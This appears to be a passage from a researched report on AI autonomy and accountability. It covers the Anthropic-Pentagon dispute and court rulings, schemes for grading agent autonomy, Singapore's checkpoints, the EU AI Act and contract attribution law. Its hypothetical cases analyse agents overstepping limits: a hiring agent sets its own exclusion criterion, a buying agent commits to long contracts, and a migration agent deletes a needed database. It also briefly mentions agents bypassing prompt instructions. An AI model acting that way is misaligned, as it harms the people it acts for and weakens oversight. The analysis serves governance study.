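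Both arguments have some force. A commander shouldn't have to interpret a supplier's terms of service during a battle, but a supplier who believes its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. A precise list of prohibited functions, agreed before deployment, would have served both sides better than the phrase "fully autonomous". In a 15 February email, published in part in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the exchanges over legal language.

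The disputed limit would not have stopped Claude from helping to choose targets, so the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's terms in full and kept using Claude inside Maven. Reuters, as quoted by Pirate Wires, had reported in January that Anthropic representatives were worried about their tools assisting "weapons targeting without sufficient human oversight". But Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company supported, and a system that waits for an officer to click hasn't removed humans from the loop entirely.

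### The designation and the court rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

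The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reads the designation as applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

There were in fact two designations under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief, and the company challenged them in separate courts. The main rulings so far are:

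- **26 March:** the federal district court in northern California temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252 of title 10, a law on military procurement.
- **April:** the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, under section 4713 of title 41, while that case continued, as Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports.
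- **27 August:** the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252.
- **25 September:** the Washington court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but not that it may punish a supplier for criticising it. The court also found no dispute that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a Claude model once the military has deployed it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

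On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had welcomed the court's earlier refusal to pause the designation, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

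## Language-model agents in civilian work

Civilian language-model agents often carry out the last step of a task themselves, while military language models usually leave it to an officer, who clicks to approve a strike. A company can tell an agent to fill a vacancy, restock the kitchen or move a website, and the agent sends the emails, places the orders and deletes the files. Lawmakers mostly wrote the rules on cars, aircraft and automated decisions for machines with narrower tasks, so the rules suit agents better in some respects than in others.

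### What sets agents apart

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to organise a two-day conference for 80 people in May. The goal is open-ended because the charity hasn't specified the city, the speakers or what would make the conference a success. The agent works out the steps itself and changes them when a hotel is full.

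A language-model agent also has no fixed operating conditions unless someone sets them. Engineers design a lane-keeping system for certain roads and speeds, and it alerts the driver to take over when the car leaves those conditions. An agent that can use a computer and a browser, however, can do almost anything a person can do with them.

An agent may also delegate. The conference agent could hand the travel bookings to a second agent, which could hand the visas to a third. Agents can work against each other too. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent in the same company blocks refunds above a certain amount. If a customer gets no refund, it is hard to say which agent made the decision, let alone which person.

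An agent can commit its user through many small actions. An agent organising a charity's event might ask a hotel to hold 60 rooms, agree a date with the main speaker and order printed programmes. A sensible person might approve each of these without much thought. Changing the date would then cost several thousand pounds, although nobody at the charity chose that date. The agent's work is neither a single important act, which the weapons rules focus on, nor a single continuous job, as in the driving rules.

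### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do calculations has a lot if it runs unsupervised all day. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

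| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Call on the agent for help and approve its suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, after asking for the user's views | Give feedback, request changes or pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve consequential actions, supply passwords and clear other obstacles |
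| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues compare the levels by imagining that the same agent is asked, at each level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The agent asks a question at both levels, but the user has to come up with the answer only at level 3.

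The decisions that count on this scale are the points where the agent involves its user. The scale is fairly easy to apply, because anyone can see what a product asks its user and when. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

The scale leaves out what an agent can do to the world. Two unsupervised agents are both at level 5 even if one sorts holiday photos and the other moves money. Feng and colleagues cover this with a separate concept, agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools, but they don't divide agency into levels. They also recognise that users may approve actions without thinking. They note that an agent that needs only one click from a user to earn money is about as risky at level 4 as at level 5.

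Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot becomes the specialist agent's user. A level 4 agent could therefore have an approver for every consequential action without a person approving any of them.

The names of the levels can mislead too. A contract that promised a "consultant-level agent" could mean nearly opposite things, depending on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes an older scale by Morris and colleagues whose levels are named after the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, the AI is a "consultant" when it acts only if a person calls on it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads the work.

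Level 5 agents are described as "fully autonomous" even though a person can still switch them off. That person would usually be described as "on the loop", so Anthropic's definition of fully autonomous weapons wouldn't cover a weapon with the same control.

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent operates, and that developers renew the certificate when the agent gets new tools or moves to a new environment. To find the level, testers would first let the agent work alone. If it reached a set success rate, it would be at level 5. Otherwise, they would add approvals, then feedback, and so on until it reached that rate.

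This test partly measures ability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent designed never to consult anyone is at level 5, but if it fails half its tasks, it would fail the level 5 test. A certificate based on that result could understate how freely the agent acts.

### Four scales instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties:

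- autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control
- efficacy, which combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people
- goal complexity, which rises from one simple goal to many subgoals that the agent must balance, and finally to goals it generates itself
- generality, the range of tasks it can handle

The autonomy scale adapts the levels for automated cars. A Waymo robotaxi gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from 2024, gets 3 for both. Separate scores are more useful to a regulator than a single number. The robotaxi needs close monitoring on the road, while the general agent is more likely to be used in a setting its developer never considered.

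Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy without tying it to one kind of act. An agent at level 3 relies on a person for "critical determinations", so a rating depends on which determinations the rater considers critical. They give AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, a 3 because people start and end its games and handle technical problems. But AlphaGo chooses every move itself, so a rater who considered the moves critical would rate it higher.

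The efficacy scale has no category for many office agents. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones in which the agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones in which it handles tangible objects. An agent that emails a rejection or deletes a live database doesn't act through a person, but it doesn't handle objects either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude's environment mainly in the mediated category while noting that Claude can also act more directly through software. That was a reasonable compromise for 2024, but it doesn't suit agents that mostly act directly through software.

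The profiles also go out of date quickly, because giving a model a memory or a payment tool can change its profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each place where people use them.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework is closer to a manual. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

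The framework separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do. Its levels of human involvement draw on Feng and colleagues, but its main advice is to set checkpoints that require a person's approval. The triggers include high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond a limit the user has set. The decision that matters is therefore whether to take a risky action, whenever it arises in the agent's work.

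This is probably the most practical of the three schemes, because an organisation can write down its checkpoints before the agent starts. IMDA also recommends enforcing them through the surrounding system where possible. An agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt, but if the payment system requires a person's approval, the agent can't make a payment without it.

One of the framework's case studies shows how hard the sorting can be. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent handles about 60 per cent of them, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It doesn't work on the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

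Dayos lets the agent handle access requests because it considers them fully reversible. Access can be revoked, but someone who has already used it to read salaries, for example, will still know them. Only the employee who made the request confirms the agent's solution beforehand, and that employee has no reason to object to getting too much access.

Checkpoints also miss actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. The conference agent could keep every order below the charity's limit and still spend far too much, unless the charity also limited the total. Another of IMDA's rules of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. That rule wouldn't have prevented the Kiro outage, because the agent shared the engineer's permissions, which were already too broad. IMDA's separate advice to give agents only the access they need would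 have helped more.

### Guidance on agents under the EU AI Act

The EU has not created a separate legal category for agents. European Commission officials write in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Commission's help site for the Act, that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Agents fit easily within the definition of an AI system because it sets no minimum level of autonomy. The officials call their views on agents "only preliminary".

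An agent's developers may need safeguards to keep it from manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways the Act prohibits. Autonomy matters more for the underlying model. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission classifies it as posing "systemic risk", a category with extra duties. Developers of such models must consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when managing risk, and a 2025 code of practice sets out how. The Act's clearest rules on autonomy therefore apply to the company that trained the model, which may know nothing about the job a user has given the agent.

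Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission published guidelines on this duty in July, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The guidelines name agents as an example and require the notice at the start of the first interaction, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. A buying agent that emails a salesperson has to identify itself as AI, unless that is already obvious. The duty does not cover agents that communicate only with other machines, so two agents can agree a sale without any notice.

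The Act's strictest rules, on high-risk systems, depend on the purpose the provider intended. This suits software built for one job better than a general assistant that can both screen job applicants and book flights. If an employer uses such an assistant for a high-risk purpose that its provider didn't intend, the employer can become the provider under Article 25. A small business could then take on duties that lawmakers designed for software companies, possibly without realising it.

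The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems may settle some of these cases. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the guidelines to influence regulators. The Commission's answer on agents doesn't address who counts as deciding when an agent chooses its own steps, or whether someone who approves a plan has overseen everything in it.

### Three cases

Three hypothetical agents show how far the civilian rules reach.

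- An employer receives 400 applications for a job. The HR manager tells an agent to invite the ten best candidates and politely turn down the rest. The agent treats three years' experience in the same industry as essential, drops 260 people who lack it, ranks the other 140 and sends 390 rejections.
- An office manager gives an agent €500 a month to keep the kitchen stocked. It accepts four subscriptions at €45 a month each, all with a minimum term of two years.
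- A developer asks an agent to move a website, skims its 40-step plan and approves it. Step 31 is to remove unused resources. The agent finds a database that nothing has connected to for a month and deletes it, but the finance team needed it every quarter.

The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, apply directly to language-model agents in civilian work, but the rules for drivers and pilots apply only by analogy.

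| | Hiring agent | Buying agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk from December 2027, so people must be able to oversee it | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, unless it is a safety component of something like a power grid |
| GDPR Article 22 | The rejections are solely automated decisions | Doesn't cover the purchases | Doesn't cover the deletion |
| Driver-style role | The agent does the job | The agent does the job | The agent does the job |
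| Pilot-style authority | The HR manager is responsible | The office manager is responsible | The developer is responsible |

Article 22 is the clearest rule for the hiring agent. The employer needs an exception, such as the applicants' explicit consent, and must then offer human intervention. These requirements would still apply if a person approved all 390 rejections with one click. Under SCHUFA, the credit-scoring case, they would probably also apply if a person read only the 30 highest-ranked applications, because the agent's ranking had already determined the outcome for the rest.

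Article 22 offers less protection against the experience requirement. Setting that requirement was the most important choice in the process, since it eliminated 260 people at once, and nobody at the company made it. But the article concerns the decision about each applicant, and it gives each of them safeguards without requiring a person to choose the criteria.

The AI Act has a similar weakness. Once its high-risk rules apply, the manager must be able to reverse the rejections, but she would have no reason to do so unless she knew about the experience requirement, which she wouldn't learn from reading polite emails.

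If the agent counts as the driver, the manager is like a passenger who only chose the destination. Under a rule like Britain's, the agent's developer would probably be responsible for the rejections, even though the developer knew nothing about this job and didn't choose the criteria. There is also no reliable moment for a handover. A car can detect heavy rain and ask the driver to take over, but the agent may not recognise that an applicant lacks the required third year of experience because of maternity leave, which could make the rejection unlawful. Treating the manager as the pilot would at least give applicants someone to complain to, although she could truthfully reply that she never saw their names.

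The buying agent stays within its monthly budget because the subscriptions cost €180 a month. But the company now owes €4,320 over two years, because the manager limited monthly spending and not the length of contracts. A rule like those used for driving would help here by making the manager define the conditions in which the agent may act alone. She could allow it to buy only monthly contracts from certain sellers, and have it refer any other purchase to her.

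The comparison with driving is misleading about who pays, because a passenger owes nothing for a robotaxi's bad driving, but the company has to pay for the subscriptions. Aviation rules fit better, because under them the manager would stay responsible even when the agent acts for her. However, a pilot can turn the aircraft around, while the office manager can't cancel a two-year contract just by overruling her agent.

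Neither EU rule helps much with the database. If it held personal data, its loss could be a data breach under the GDPR, but the agent made no decision about a person. A driver-style rule would treat the developer who approved the plan like a passenger who agreed to a route. That is too lenient towards someone who approved the removal of unused resources without asking which ones. A pilot-style rule would make the developer responsible for all 40 steps, which seems harsh because the plan couldn't include a database that the agent hadn't yet found.

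The weapons definitions fit this case better than the civilian rules do. The developer approved a class of things to delete, and the agent selected the specific item. Under both the US directive and the UN text, choosing the class doesn't count as choosing the target.

Under Germany's rules for driverless cars, a car may need its technical supervisor to approve a manoeuvre. The database agent could similarly pause for approval at step 31 and show the database's name, its size and when someone last used it. IMDA's checkpoint for permanent deletion would have the same effect, as long as approving the plan beforehand didn't count as approving the deletion.

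### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The kitchen subscriptions raise the question of whether a contract can bind someone who never saw it. In most of the United States it can, under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states written long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

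The Act calls software that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". In the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction* provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew about or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The drafters' official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so its actions count as that person's.

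The Act's rule on mistakes mainly protects people who make an error while dealing with someone else's machine, such as ordering 100 books when they meant 10. They can undo the order if the machine had no way for them to correct the error and they meet some further conditions. The office manager made no such error, because her own agent chose the subscriptions.

The UN's trade-law commission updated this approach for AI in a model law of July 2024, later published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law isn't binding until a country enacts it. It covers any computer system that can act without the "necessary review or intervention of a natural person", including systems whose behaviour isn't fully predictable. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it.

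Article 7 of the model law determines whose act a system's action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, it applies. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if that person didn't know about the individual steps or the result was unexpected. In unclear cases, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

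The model law also deals with delegation more firmly than the schemes for grading autonomy do. Feng and colleagues allow a chatbot to be another agent's user. Under the model law, software has no will or legal personality of its own, so a court would have to attribute the chatbot's actions to a person or company. The court could still find it hard to choose between several companies whose agents took part in one order.

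Once a court has attributed an act to someone, it still has to apply the ordinary rules on things like mistake and breach of contract to decide whether that party is liable. A Canadian case about a chatbot shows the two steps fairly clearly.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

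In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He separately found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

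Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so the ruling doesn't establish that a chatbot can agree to a contract. It is also a small-claims decision. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step, because earlier law focused on tools that follow a fixed program.

### Attribution without a decider

Contract law therefore holds someone responsible for a machine's act without identifying anyone who decided on it. This has the advantage that a seller can rely on an order without checking whether a person read it, and a buyer can't escape a bad deal by blaming the software. It also removes the reason to add a meaningless approval button, since the contract binds the office manager's company whether or not she clicked.

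The main objection in principle is that a contract is supposed to express what the parties want. UNCITRAL's guide notes that advances in AI have renewed doubts about whether the output of an unpredictable system can express its user's will. The office manager wanted milk and coffee, and it seems strange to say she willed a two-year commitment. The commission considered adding a rule on how to establish what a party intends or knows when a machine acts, but left the question to the courts.

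The objection is weaker than it looks, because people often enter contracts without any detailed intention. Someone who signs a lease without reading it usually has to honour it, and most shoppers never read the terms they accept online. The manager did intend the agent to buy things for the company, and the law can treat that as enough for ordinary purchases. This reasoning becomes less convincing the further a purchase is from anything she might have had in mind.

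Article 8 of the model law, an optional rule, covers such results. The other party can't rely on a machine's act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the agent orders 400 office chairs for a company with 12 employees. A supplier that has sold the company two chairs a year for a decade should probably realise that something is wrong, but a new supplier could reasonably assume it was dealing with a large firm.

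The rule wouldn't help with the subscriptions, because buyers often accept a long minimum term to get a low price, so the sellers had no reason to suspect a mistake. The rule is also harder to apply when both sides use agents. A court can ask what a reasonable seller would have known, but it isn't clear whether a reasonable seller would read an order that its software accepts in two seconds.

A more practical objection is that users bear the risk of behaviour they can't control. The office manager didn't train the model and couldn't have predicted that it would tend to buy subscriptions. The model law preserves any claim she may have against the agent's supplier, but that claim could be worth little if the supplier's terms exclude it. Still, the seller usually has even less control over the buyer's agent, so it makes sense for the buyer to pay first and then try to recover the money from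 the supplier.

The model law encourages businesses to divide these risks in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute hasn't yet approved them.

Attribution rules work best between two parties who both chose to trade. They help the 260 people the hiring agent dropped much less, because those people already know which employer rejected them and have no contract to enforce. The applicants need someone to check whether three years' experience was a sensible requirement, and the attribution rules don't make anyone do that.
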